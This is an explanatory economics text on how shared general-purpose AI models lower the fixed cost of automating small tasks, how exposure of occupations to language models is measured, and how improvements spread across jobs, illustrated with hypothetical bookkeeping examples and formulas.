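An inspection service that does one task for every factory in the country is still task-specific AI. Google Translate, too, was a narrow system with a vast number of users. The jump to 88% or 99.6% is therefore evidence for the effect of sharing a system among users, which doesn't require a general-purpose model. A general-purpose model can also be shared among tasks, which matters most for work that too few firms do to justify a dedicated service.

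Let n be the number of times a firm does a task during the life of a system, and F the fixed cost of a system for that task alone. The firm should automate if

F/n + c < w/a.

The minimum viable scale is therefore n = F/(w/a − c). For a shared general-purpose model, let B be the cost of building it, N the number of times all customers use it for all purposes, and A what the firm spends to fit it to this particular task. The condition becomes

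A/n + B/N + c < w/a.

In both conditions, c now includes checking the output and the expected cost of mistakes, and it may differ between the two systems.

B is enormous, but it is spread over so many uses that it hardly matters to any one user. If a developer spent $500 million on a model and customers used it 100 billion times, each use would have to contribute half a cent to recover that spending. For a small task, the important comparison is between A and F. The argument that general-purpose models make small tasks worth automating rests on the claim that connecting and instructing an existing model costs much less than building a system.

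The second condition assumes that the developer charges no more than its costs. Brookings attaches a similar assumption to the 88% estimate, and warns that high fixed costs could leave some markets with a single supplier. That supplier could charge customers almost as much as they paid the workers its model replaces. Customers would still replace workers but save little, so the productivity effect would be weak.

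### Ten small tasks

To see the effect of a lower fixed cost, suppose the staff of the bookkeeping office in the earlier example, who cost $30 an hour, also have ten small tasks. All figures here are hypothetical. A separate system for each task costs $50,000 a year, plus $1 for each hour of work it replaces. Fitting a shared model to a task costs $5,000 a year, plus $3 for each hour replaced, which includes part of the cost of building the model.

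| Task | Hours a year | Cost with people | Cost with a separate system | Cost with a shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting incoming documents | 4,000 | $120,000 | $54,000 | $17,000 |
| Chasing missing receipts | 2,000 | $60,000 | $52,000 | $11,000 |
| Matching payments to invoices | 1,500 | $45,000 | $51,500 | $9,500 |
| Drafting payment reminders | 1,000 | $30,000 | $51,000 | $8,000 |
| Updating client records | 600 | $18,000 | $50,600 | $6,800 |
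| Checking mileage claims | 400 | $12,000 | $50,400 | $6,200 |
| Translating foreign invoices | 300 | $9,000 | $50,300 | $5,900 |
| Writing up client meetings | 200 | $6,000 | $50,200 | $5,600 |
| Summarising tax notices | 120 | $3,600 | $50,120 | $5,360 |
| Renaming scanned files | 80 | $2,400 | $50,080 | $5,240 |

The office automates only the first two tasks with separate systems but eight with a shared model, even though the shared model costs three times as much to run. The six additional tasks, none of which would have attracted an engineer's attention, take 4,000 hours a year in total, as much as the largest task and equal to two full-time jobs. But those hours are spread across 250 people, so the office can employ two fewer people only if it can rearrange the remaining work.

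The result depends almost entirely on the $5,000 cost of fitting the model to each task. If that cost were $40,000 a year instead, the office would automate three tasks, only one more than with separate systems. People would still do the other seven, even though the model could do them.

### Scale and the substitution of AI for labour

In *AI and Scale* (2026), Lashkari, Li and colleagues built fixed costs per task into a model of the whole economy and applied it to computer vision. They found that scale, or how much of a task a firm does, explains about 63% of the differences between tasks in AI's cost advantage over people. That is more than all other factors combined, including how hard the task is. The share was about three quarters in the March 2026 draft, so the exact figure depends on how the researchers set up the model.

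Using American data for 2023 and the recent fall in computing prices, they project that vision automation will reach 23% of firms by 2035. Because large firms automate first, these firms would employ 60% of workers. That 60% includes everyone who works at a firm using the technology, not just those who lose work to it. Svanberg and colleagues' 23% was a share of pay, so the match between the two figures is a coincidence.

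As automation proceeds, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI also falls from above one to below one. Suppose AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by using 15% more AI per worker, their spending on AI rises relative to wages, and labour's share of income falls. If they use only 5% more, their spending on AI falls relative to wages, and labour's share rises. Lashkari and colleagues therefore project that labour's share will first fall and then recover.

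Fixed costs are a likely explanation. At first, each drop in the price of computing makes more tasks worth the fixed cost of automating them, so firms replace a lot of labour. Once most of the suitable tasks are automated, cheaper computing mainly reduces the cost of work that machines already do. In the March draft, real wages rise throughout and output is about 7% higher by 2075.

These projections concern vision tasks, which make up a small part of the economy and which firms must pay to automate one at a time. A technology with low fixed costs could make many more tasks worth automating in a short time. The first phase, in which labour's share falls, could then be faster and affect far more workers than these projections suggest.

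### Moving computing power between occupations

Besides lowering fixed costs, a general-purpose model lets the same machines switch to different work when demand shifts. The computers running a language model can translate contracts in the morning and check invoices in the afternoon. If a carmaker closes a production line, it can sell its welding robots to another manufacturer, but the robots can't switch to office work such as checking invoices.

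Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, worked out what this means for wages. In their model, firms rent computing power and turn it into AI agents that all have the same knowledge. The agents can do routine work or help people with harder problems, and each can replace a person who knows as much as it does. Because the owners of computing power rent it to the highest bidder, its price is the same for every kind of work. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, also allocates computing power among tasks and measures the result in "digital workers", the number of people who would be needed to do the same work.

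Ide and Talamàs measure knowledge by the fraction of problems that a person or an AI agent can solve. Suppose each solved problem is worth $1 and an agent solves 60% of them. Renting the computing power to run it then costs 60 cents per problem attempted. A person with the same knowledge also earns 60 cents, because no firm will pay more for the same work. That person earned more before AI arrived. People who can solve a much larger share of problems than the AI can gain by directing cheap agents.

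The single price of computing power links otherwise unrelated occupations. Suppose an hour of computing power could replace an hour of work in either bookkeeping or drug research. If research firms will pay $50 for it, the bookkeeping office keeps its $30-an-hour staff. If new data centres bring the price down to $10, computing power becomes cheaper than bookkeepers, translators and customer service staff at the same time. Scarce computing power therefore protects workers when other users will pay more for it than the workers' output is worth, but many occupations can lose that protection at once. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) argues that if computing power can do all economically valuable work, wages converge in the long run to what the computing power needed to do the same work could earn elsewhere.

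Computing power was already partly movable before general-purpose AI. The narrow vision systems in Svanberg and colleagues' estimates also run on computers that firms rent by the hour, and the owner could always rent those computers to someone else. But the trained model couldn't be moved to a different kind of task. A computer that had been inspecting pills couldn't translate contracts until someone supplied a translation model. General-purpose models remove that step, though not the cost of fitting the model to the next firm's work.

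Computing power is also hard to expand quickly. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) treats it as a specialised form of capital, because a firm can't turn its existing buildings and machinery into computer chips. So when AI becomes able to do new tasks, people keep doing some of them until there are enough chips. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with people's time, but that there is more work than people and machines combined can do. This second assumption rules out unemployment. When they drop it and let computing power exceed the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

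### Costs that remain for each task

Sharing a model does not reduce the costs that arise inside each firm. Someone has to connect the model to the firm's records, tell it how the firm does things, check its work and take responsibility for its mistakes. An agent that does several adjacent steps may save some of the cost of linking those steps, but the firm still has to set up the agent.

One manufacturer in Svanberg and colleagues' case studies wanted customers to send photographs of broken parts so that software could work out which replacement to ship. Svanberg and colleagues thought it unlikely that the developer of a general model would ever have enough images of one company's parts. That argument is now somewhat weaker, because the models that Megahed and Chen tested could inspect new products without retraining. The manufacturer might no longer need to train its own model, but somebody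 would still have to photograph the parts and test the results.

Language tasks may be easier to automate than vision tasks. Svanberg and colleagues note that language skills seem to carry over better from one setting to another, and that firms already hold large amounts of text, such as emails and customer support chats. But they expect many language tasks to need specialised knowledge about a firm's products.

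Checking the AI's work reduces the hours saved more than the number of tasks automated. If the bookkeeping office's staff had to spend a third of the original time checking the shared model's work, seven of the ten tasks would be worth automating, down from eight, but the hours saved would fall from 10,000 to about 6,500. The office would therefore need noticeably more people than if no checking were required.

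Liability can rule out automation. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) states the general condition that moving work from a person to an AI agent saves money only if the agent costs less once risk is included. Suppose that filing a tax form takes a bookkeeper 20 minutes, or $10 of labour, and that a serious error costs the office $20,000. If the bookkeeper makes such an error once in 1,000 forms and the software makes it twice, the software saves $10 of labour per form but adds $20 of expected losses. If an error cost $50 instead, the added expected loss would be 5 cents per form. A firm may therefore automate a difficult task with harmless errors before an easy one with expensive errors.

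Running costs can also be higher than the 40 cents an hour in the vision estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that improvements in AI have increasingly come from additional training after the initial stage and from using more computing power each time a model runs. In *GATE*, firms can use extra computing power to automate a task that is too hard for a model at its normal running cost, and harder tasks need more of it. Firms don't have to build a new model, but they pay for the extra computing power on every use. Unlike B, that cost doesn't shrink as more customers share the model.

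The size of all these costs is still uncertain for language models. Svanberg and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers still had to measure what share of language tasks need no further training. Li and colleagues argue that their framework applies to language models too, but their numbers come from computer vision, as do those of Lashkari and colleagues. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) are testing AI on more than 3,000 tasks from the labour market and asking workers to evaluate the results. This should help show which tasks AI can do well enough to be useful, but we can't tell from a good test result what a firm would pay to get the same result from its own files.

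Ide and Talamàs cite a survey of about 100 of the largest American companies, in which 94% used existing general-purpose models and 6% were building specialised models of their own. This is indirect evidence that adapting an existing model costs most of these companies less than building one. But these are the firms best able to afford either, so we can infer little from the survey about whether a bakery could afford to adapt a model.

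### When specialised models are cheaper

General-purpose models can outperform specialised ones even on the tasks the specialised models were built for. Ide and Talamàs point to comparisons from 2023 in which ChatGPT outperformed BloombergGPT, a language model trained on financial data, on various finance tasks, and GPT-4 outperformed specialist models on medical tests. These comparisons measured quality, but a firm that repeats one task millions of times also cares about the cost of each repetition.

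Suppose a general-purpose model reads a delivery note for one cent, while a small specialised model does it equally well for a tenth of a cent but costs $90,000 to build. The specialised model is cheaper overall only if the firm has more than 10 million notes to read. A parcel company might read that many in weeks, but a furniture shop never will. Similarly, in an extension of Ide and Talamàs's economic model, less capable AI stays in use alongside the best AI only if it needs much less computing power.

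General-purpose and specialised models can coexist in the market. Kaye, Smith and Thompson tracked the 108,074 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They found that major developers often release several models at once that differ in size, speed and the tasks they specialise in. A firm can therefore start with a general-purpose model and switch to a smaller one for any task that turns out to be large enough to justify the switch.

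The switch to a cheaper system affects workers less than the original decision to automate, because software is already doing the task. It may help them a little, since the lower cost strengthens the productivity effect without replacing more of them.

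## How many occupations one model reaches, and how its improvements spread

A firm saves money by sharing one model among many tasks only if the model can do those tasks. Since 2023, researchers have estimated how many occupations language models could reach, mostly by asking people or language models to judge long lists of tasks. More recently, they have studied what people do with the models and whether the models improve at many kinds of work at once. If they do, one new model could shift demand for labour in otherwise unrelated occupations.

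### Scoring occupations by their tasks

Most exposure scores start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks occupations down into tasks. The version that Eloundou and colleagues used lists 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, such as cashing cheques for the patrons of a casino. Raters sorted the tasks into three groups:

- No exposure: a language model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
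- Direct exposure: a worker with nothing but a chat window like ChatGPT's could do the task equally well in half the time or less.
- Exposure with added software: the model alone would not halve the time, but developers could build software around it that would.

Drafting a letter from notes might belong in the second group. Answering a client's question from ten years of the firm's files would belong in the third, because someone first has to connect the model to the files. "Equally well" meant that the recipient of the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The researchers admit that a threshold of one half is somewhat arbitrary. They set it high because they expected actual time savings to be smaller than the raters' estimates.

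Three summary measures follow from this sorting. If d is the share of an occupation's tasks with direct exposure, and s the share with exposure only through added software, then

α = d, β = d + 0.5s, and ζ = d + s.

A bookkeeper with 20 tasks, of which four are directly exposed and eight need added software, would score 20% on α, 40% on β and 60% on ζ. The half weight in β allows for the extra investment the software requires, but it is a convention, since nobody measured that investment.

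| Measure | Average share of an occupation's tasks, by human ratings | Workers with at least half of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| α, the model alone | 14% | 3% |
| β, added software at half weight | 30% | 19% |
| ζ, added software at full weight | 46% | 49% |

The 2023 estimate that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed also uses β. These estimates are now mostly of historical interest, but the gap between α and ζ still matters. In the human ratings, exposure across all tasks rose from about 15% with the model alone (α) to 47% with added software (ζ). The figure with added software was 56% in GPT-4's ratings. At least two thirds of the exposure therefore depended on software that developers had yet to build or sell widely.

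Different occupations often need different software built on the same model. Eloundou and colleagues mention a legal research tool and a coding assistant, both built on language models, but neither would help an architect. Some of the wide reach they found therefore depends on specialised products that share a model. Agents reduce this dependence because they can operate existing software without a developer first building a product for each occupation.

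### Robots, earlier software and language models

Researchers had already scored other technologies in similar ways. The economist Michael Webb compared task descriptions with the wording of patents for robots, software and AI. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne took experts' judgements about some occupations and used a statistical model to extend them to the rest. According to Colombo and colleagues, Frey and Osborne estimated that up to 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how Edward Felten and colleagues asked 2,000 people whether each of ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation and strategy games, could help with each of 52 human abilities. The researchers then worked out which occupations depend on those abilities.

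Eloundou and colleagues tested how well eight earlier scores, with and without data on pay, predicted their own scores for about 680 occupations.

| What the earlier score measures | Relation to language-model exposure, with the other scores held constant |
|---|---|
| Robots, from patents | Strongly negative |
| Routine manual work | Strongly negative |
| Software, from patents | Positive |
| Routine office and other mental work | Positive |
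| AI, from patents | Weakly positive |
| Suitability for machine learning, from ratings of work activities | Positive |
| Felten and colleagues' ten AI applications | Mostly none |
| Frey and Osborne's risk of automation | Slightly negative or none |

An occupation 50 points higher on Webb's 100-point robot scale had about 19 percentage points less exposure to language models in the human ratings, a large difference given that the average occupation scored only 29%. By industry, information processing had high exposure to language models, while manufacturing, agriculture and mining had low exposure. Language models therefore reach different workers than robots do, and a job that was safe from one technology may not be safe from the other.

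A single score for how easily machines in general could do a job hides this difference. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) scores tasks separately for several kinds of technology. The share of an occupation's work suited to systems like language models has a correlation of 0.78 with one of Eloundou and colleagues' scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The share that involves physical work has a correlation of 0.72 with Webb's robot scores. When the *Atlas* combines its scores into one measure of overall exposure, the correlations fall to 0.22 and 0.05.

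Scores that combine several technologies can still be higher for office work. Colombo and colleagues used three small language models to rate how well language models, image-processing systems and robots together could do each O\*NET task. By their measure, about a third of American employment is highly exposed, and 88% of that third is in jobs that require graduate or postgraduate education. However, the raters were language models, which may have less information about what robots can do.

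Earlier scores and pay together explain between 60% and 72% of the variation in Eloundou and colleagues' scores. Some of the remaining 28% to 40% must be noise, so not all of it reflects language models reaching new kinds of work. When the researchers gave GPT-4 two slightly different versions of the rubric, its two sets of β ratings for the same tasks had a correlation of only about 0.7.

Even if an occupation's exposure score were the same in 2019 and 2023, an employer's costs of using AI for that work could be very different. Felten and colleagues scored ten applications together, but in 2019 a firm that wanted both image recognition and translation needed a separate system for each.

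### How much depends on the rater

Eloundou and colleagues' human raters knew language models well but did not necessarily know the jobs. They mostly judged general work activities without seeing which occupations involved them. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers casino cashiers, who hand over cash in person, as well as online merchants, who never meet their customers. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with OpenAI, which sells the technology, and they labelled many of the tasks themselves.

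People and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure for about 81% of tasks. The human raters marked 15% of tasks as directly exposed and GPT-4 marked 14%, so if both had picked those tasks at random, they would still have agreed about 75% of the time, because most tasks would have received a "no" from both. The correlation between their ratings was just 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when tasks that need added software also counted as exposed, and the ratings agreed better still when averaged across each occupation. But GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed with added software, while people rated only 15 that way. The human list included mathematicians, which is surprising given what models could do in early 2023.

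Exposure ratings from newer models still vary widely. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) describes a test in which Yin and colleagues applied the same rubric with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The three models agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, so changing the model that does the rating could more than triple an estimate of the share of work exposed to AI.

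Eloundou and colleagues' ratings also cover only technical feasibility, as *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out, and only for separate tasks whose results someone can verify. The ratings are more useful for ranking occupations than for estimating what share of work AI could do.

### What people use the models for

Records of chatbot conversations can be used to check the raters' judgments. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2024. They used a language model to match each conversation to O\*NET's 332 broader work activities, such as responding to customer inquiries. Each occupation's score depends on whether its activities appear often enough in the conversations, how often Copilot completed the task, and how much of each activity it could help with.

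Weighted by employment, the Copilot scores have a correlation of 0.73 with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, so the raters predicted fairly well which occupations the models would suit. They were less accurate about how exposure relates to pay. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure generally rose with wages, but the Copilot scores correlate only weakly with wages (0.13). One reason is that sales and customer service jobs consist largely of giving people information, and many of them are not well paid. Earlier studies also gave small occupations as much weight as large ones, which may explain part of the disagreement.

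Use became more varied over those nine months. Three quarters of what people wanted help with fell into 20 kinds of activity in the first month and 28 in the last. But Tomlinson and colleagues cite another analysis of the same period in which individual users narrowed their range of tasks. Most likely, new users brought new kinds of work while existing users settled into a few regular uses.

More recently, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models in April 2026. It found work-related use in 68% of occupations, which together employ 88% of American workers. In the median occupation with observed use for individual tasks, people used Gemini for 21% of the tasks. They used it for at least half of the tasks in only 11% of occupations, and for at least three quarters in 3%, including software testers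 and human resources specialists.

The 88% figure includes every US worker in an occupation once at least 50 people worldwide have used Gemini for that occupation's tasks. Google infers the occupation from the conversation, so it doesn't know whether the user has that job. The figure is good evidence that the model is useful for some work in most occupations, but very little can be learned from it about how many workers use the model.

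The depth of use within occupations is harder to compare between companies. In the Google data, AI was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 30% of occupations. Iscenko and colleagues note that Anthropic reported 36% in an early study of its model Claude, and later 49% after combining several reports. Some of that increase is automatic, because a task that appears in one report stays in the combined total. Google also discards more data to protect privacy, which makes the comparison harder. Both companies' figures are still consistent with AI being used in many occupations, but for a modest share of the tasks in most of them.

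Google also found that attempts to hand over a whole task made up less than 10% of conversations about work such as design or testing hypotheses. But the data exclude the content of paid use through Gemini's programming interface, which many businesses use to build AI into their own systems. A firm that had completely automated its invoicing might not appear in the data, so the result is better evidence of how people use AI in chat than of how much work is automated.

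These are companies' data about their own products, and customers differ from company to company. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that ChatGPT users do more writing and Claude users more programming and mathematics. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic linked Claude conversations from August and November 2025 to 17,998 tasks, but their measure of "observed exposure" also relies partly on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, as *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* explains. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that a score mixing usage records with ratings can't serve as independent evidence of adoption, because it is partly based on theory.

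Surveys avoid some of these difficulties. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024. Workers in more exposed occupations were much more likely to use generative AI, which supports the ratings without relying on any AI company's records. But only 12% of workers used it for their job, and the share ranged from under 3% to about a quarter across countries. Exposure led to use more often where workers had degrees, did more abstract work and had a say in workplace decisions. In US surveys that Henseke cites, the share of workers using generative AI on the job rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026.

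### Whether improvements arrive together

How fast employment could change depends more on how a model's improvements spread across occupations than on how many occupations it reaches at one moment. A better spam filter did not help translators, but a better language model might help with both spam filtering and translation. It might also improve mainly at whatever its developer trained it to do.

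Mertens and colleagues have published the most thorough test. They distinguish "crashing waves", in which a model quickly goes from failing to succeeding on a narrow set of tasks, from "rising tides", in which it gets gradually better at many. They used GPT-4 to select O\*NET tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, and collected up to two written examples of each. Five of 41 models attempted each example. People with experience of the job then graded the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits. They gave more than 60,000 grades on 6,648 tasks.

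Across all the models, 60% of answers were acceptable as they stood. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Longer tasks were harder, but only slightly:

log-odds of an acceptable answer = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes a person would need).

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The formula predicts success on about 69% of six-minute tasks, 63% of one-hour tasks and 57% of ten-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to earlier data on software and research tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and found a slope of −1.08, four times as steep. A curve with that slope and the same 63% at one hour would give 84% at six minutes and 37% at ten hours.

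With the steep curve, models can soon go from failing most tasks of a certain length to completing most of them, while their success rate on much shorter tasks has little room to improve. With the flat one, success rates improve by similar amounts on tasks of all lengths, which is what Mertens and colleagues observed. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% to over 70%, and the curves for newer models had almost exactly the same slope as those for older ones. Larger models, by contrast, outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

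A flat curve concerns the length of tasks, not their subject, so it doesn't prove that unrelated occupations gain together. A model could improve on programming tasks of every length and on nothing else. The comparison between groups of occupations is more relevant, and it shows that newer models did better by broadly similar amounts in most of the 22 groups. Average success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, though the latter figure covers only text-based tasks. Some groups also had few grades, with only 600 for legal work compared with more than 6,000 for management.

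The tests were easier than real work in that each prompt contained all the information the model needed, so it never had to find a file, use other software or ask a colleague. But the models had to answer in at most 700 words, which may have hurt their performance on some tasks. Many employers would need a success rate well above 70%. If an employer required 80%, the best models in the study could handle only tasks of about five minutes or less.

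Mertens and colleagues extend this trend to project that by 2030 models will give acceptable answers to between 88% and 97% of these tasks. They consider this a fast scenario because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, although developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power so quickly. The survey's data end in 2025, so the success rates it found are already out of date, but it still provides the best available evidence on how gains spread.

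### Uneven progress in software and research

METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, they had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

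Mertens and colleagues found an even shorter doubling time, 2.7 months, in data that show gradual progress. Both findings can hold because success rates in their data fall only slowly as tasks get longer. A model that can do tasks twice as long with the same success is only about 2 percentage points more successful on a task of any given length. They therefore prefer to measure progress by changes in the success rate. A time horizon that doubles several times a year can reflect dramatic change in programming, but it does not imply equally dramatic change in office work in general.

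The slopes may differ because the kinds of task differ. METR's earlier tasks were mostly well-defined software and research work, and a program may not run at all if one line is wrong, whereas a report with one weak paragraph may still be acceptable. Mertens and colleagues also considered two other explanations. METR's data include very short tasks, but leaving out the shortest hardly changed the slope. Errors in workers' estimates of how long tasks take could flatten the curve, but the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of more than five to explain the whole difference.

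Progress also seems slower on tasks whose answers are hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt tasks and reward it for good results. This is easiest when a computer can check the results. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found faster progress on three measures, but these measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and the group cautions that the speed-up may not be general.

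Even within a single workplace, AI agents' success varies a lot from task to task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's use of agents in its own research, estimated that in October 2026 they succeeded without human help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing the code that delivers models to users. An outsider might have considered the two tasks equally technical.

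Coding agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks, but improved on them by about as much. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both rates rose by about 22 points, which resembles the rising tide that Mertens and colleagues found, though the rise was much faster. However, the researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and may have learned over those months which ones to keep for themselves. The figures are also OpenAI's own estimates.

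A model's success rate may therefore rise on nearly every task and still be three times as high on one task as on another. For an occupation, the average success rate matters less than which tasks have the lowest rates, because people will probably keep doing those tasks the longest.

### Where the next improvements may come

If progress depends on which tasks developers can train a model to do, exposure scores based on what models can do now may point to the wrong occupations. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had language models rate O\*NET tasks by how well reinforcement learning would work on them. The criteria included whether someone can verify the result and whether a developer can cheaply simulate the setting. Data entry, proofreading and payroll work scored highest. Power plant operators and railroad conductors also scored high, though they handle little text and score low on Eloundou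 and colleagues' measure. Musicians, chief executives and microbiologists scored low for reinforcement learning but high on Eloundou and colleagues' measure.

Their index is a forecast about training, and it also uses language models as raters. The raters agree closely, at least on this rubric. When two other models rated the same tasks, each one's occupational scores had a correlation of about 0.97 with the main model's. Similar models can agree and still be wrong, but these ratings avoid the worst of the instability that Yin and colleagues found.

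The method also requires work specific to each task, as task-specific AI did when engineers collected images for each inspection system. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe start-ups that build virtual workplaces, with an email inbox and a web browser, where a model can practise a particular white-collar job. A general-purpose model may therefore owe some of its breadth to many separate investments in particular tasks. But the developer makes those investments once for all its customers, who get the results in the same product.

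Researchers don't yet know how much training a model on one task improves its performance on others. Mertens and colleagues found gains in most kinds of text work, including tasks with no single right answer. Skills learned from programming and mathematics could have carried over to management and social work, or developers could have trained their models on those fields directly. The immediate effect on workers in those fields is the same either way, but if skills do carry over, improving models in neglected occupations would take much less work.

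### What one new release can change

An improvement to Google Translate could change the market for translation without affecting software that reads X-rays. Their developers had different data and made progress at different times. The developer of a shared model can release one new version to a translation agency, a bookkeeping office and a software company on the same day. Customers that have already paid to connect the model to their records don't have to pay most of that fixed cost again, although a careful firm will test the new version before relying on it.

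The same improvement can have very different effects because employers need different levels of reliability. In the hypothetical example below, a new release raises the success rate on every task by 10 percentage points.

| Task | Success needed | Before the release | After the release | Worth handing over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a restaurant menu | 60% | 55% | 65% | Yes, from now on |
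| Drafting payment reminders | 80% | 75% | 85% | Yes, from now on |
| Sorting customer emails | 70% | 75% | 85% | Yes, as before |
| Filing tax forms without review | 99.9% | 80% | 90% | No |

One improvement to a general-purpose model can bring its performance on two unrelated tasks up to the level employers need. With task-specific AI, that would have taken two separate improvements, probably in different years. But a general improvement doesn't bring every task to that level at once, and someone who files tax forms may notice no change for several more releases. Simultaneous job losses would require many tasks to be just below the level employers need, and we can't tell from success rates alone how many are.

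Physical work also limits how many occupations a model can reach. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's main rating model classified 43.9% of tasks as needing substantial physical involvement, and 47 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, had no tasks that software could learn to do by itself. A new language model can still improve diagnosis in some manual trades, although a person has to do the repair. Iscenko and colleagues found car mechanics using Gemini to interpret test results and trace electrical faults, often with photographs.

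## When a technology covers one task in a job and when it covers most of them

A customer service chatbot may be able to answer most of a call centre worker's questions from customers, though not always well, while other software takes over only one task in a job. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) use a model to explain why the concentration of exposure across a job's tasks matters for employment even when average exposure is the same.

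### How cheaper software changes a job

In the model, each task in an occupation combines labour with task-specific capital, which is mostly software, such as a system that files expense reports. New technology lowers the quality-adjusted price of this capital. The size of the improvement in a task, ε, is the fall in the natural logarithm of that price. If ε is 0, the price hasn't changed, and if ε is 1, it has fallen by 63%.

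A lower price has four effects:

1. Firms use more software and less labour in the task. How much less depends on ν, the elasticity of substitution between software and labour.
2. Workers spend less time on that task and more on the others in their job.
3. The occupation's work now costs the firm less, so the firm uses more of it and less of other occupations' work. The strength of this response depends on χ, the elasticity of substitution between occupations.
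4. The firm's total costs fall, and the productivity effect raises its demand for every occupation.

For small changes, these effects add up to

change in log employment ≈ ζηₘ × m + (ζηₒ² / 2β) × C + G.

Mean exposure, m, is the average of ε over the occupation's tasks, weighted by their importance. Concentration, C, is the variance of ε, which is the weighted average of (ε − m)². G includes the gains from the firm's higher productivity and new products, and economy-wide changes in demand. ζ measures how readily people move into a job when its pay rises, and β measures how quickly returns diminish as someone spends more time on a task.

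The effect of mean exposure depends on

ηₘ = −sₖ(ν − χ) / [ζ + νsₖ + χ(1 − sₖ)],

where sₖ is capital's share of the cost of a task. The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends on ν and χ. If software replaces labour within a task more easily than one occupation replaces another, ν is larger than χ and mean exposure lowers employment. The first term turns positive when χ is larger than ν. Suppose software makes market researchers far more productive but can do little without them. If the firm can easily use market research in place of sales visits, it may hire more researchers and fewer salespeople.

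The effect of concentration depends on

ηₒ = −sₖβ(ν − ψ) / [(1 − β) + β(νsₖ + ψ(1 − sₖ))],

where ψ is the elasticity of substitution between the tasks in a job. The equation for employment squares ηₒ, so concentration can't lower employment. When software takes over expense reports and nothing else, workers can spend the time they save on tasks where software is no help, which makes them more valuable to the firm. When software improves equally at every task, they have no such task to move to.

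Hampole and colleagues derive the same two measures from the more familiar model in which machines take over a task entirely, so the result doesn't depend on assuming that people and software share every task.

### A job with five equal tasks

Suppose a bookkeeper has five equally important tasks: checking invoices, matching payments, chasing receipts, preparing accounts and advising clients. A specialised tool improves invoice checking by 1 and the other four tasks by 0. Mean exposure is then 1/5 = 0.2, and concentration is (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²)/5 = 0.16. If software for each task improved by 0.2 instead, mean exposure would still be 0.2, but concentration would be 0.

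Calculating the effect on employment from these measures requires values for the equation's other symbols. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) chose values for a nearly identical model in *Technology and Labor Markets*: ν = 4.63, χ = 1.34, ψ = 0.5, β = 0.5, ζ = 0.42 and a capital share of 40%. With these values, the first two terms come to about −0.18 × m + 0.115 × C. The table leaves out G, so it shows employment before any gains from the firm's growth.

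| Improvement in software | Mean exposure | Concentration | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in one task | 0.2 | 0.16 | −1.7% |
| 0.2 in every task | 0.2 | 0 | −3.5% |
| 1 in four tasks | 0.8 | 0.16 | −12% |
| 1 in every task | 1 | 0 | −16% |

The first row represents a specialised tool, and the second represents a general-purpose model that is slightly useful for everything. Both have the same mean exposure, but the general-purpose model eliminates twice as many jobs because the bookkeeper has no unaffected task to turn to.

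A capable general-purpose model is more like the last row, where software for every task improves as much as invoice checking did in the first row, and employment falls by 16%. In this example, almost nine tenths of the difference in employment between the two rows comes from the higher mean improvement across tasks, and about a tenth comes from the improvement being less concentrated.

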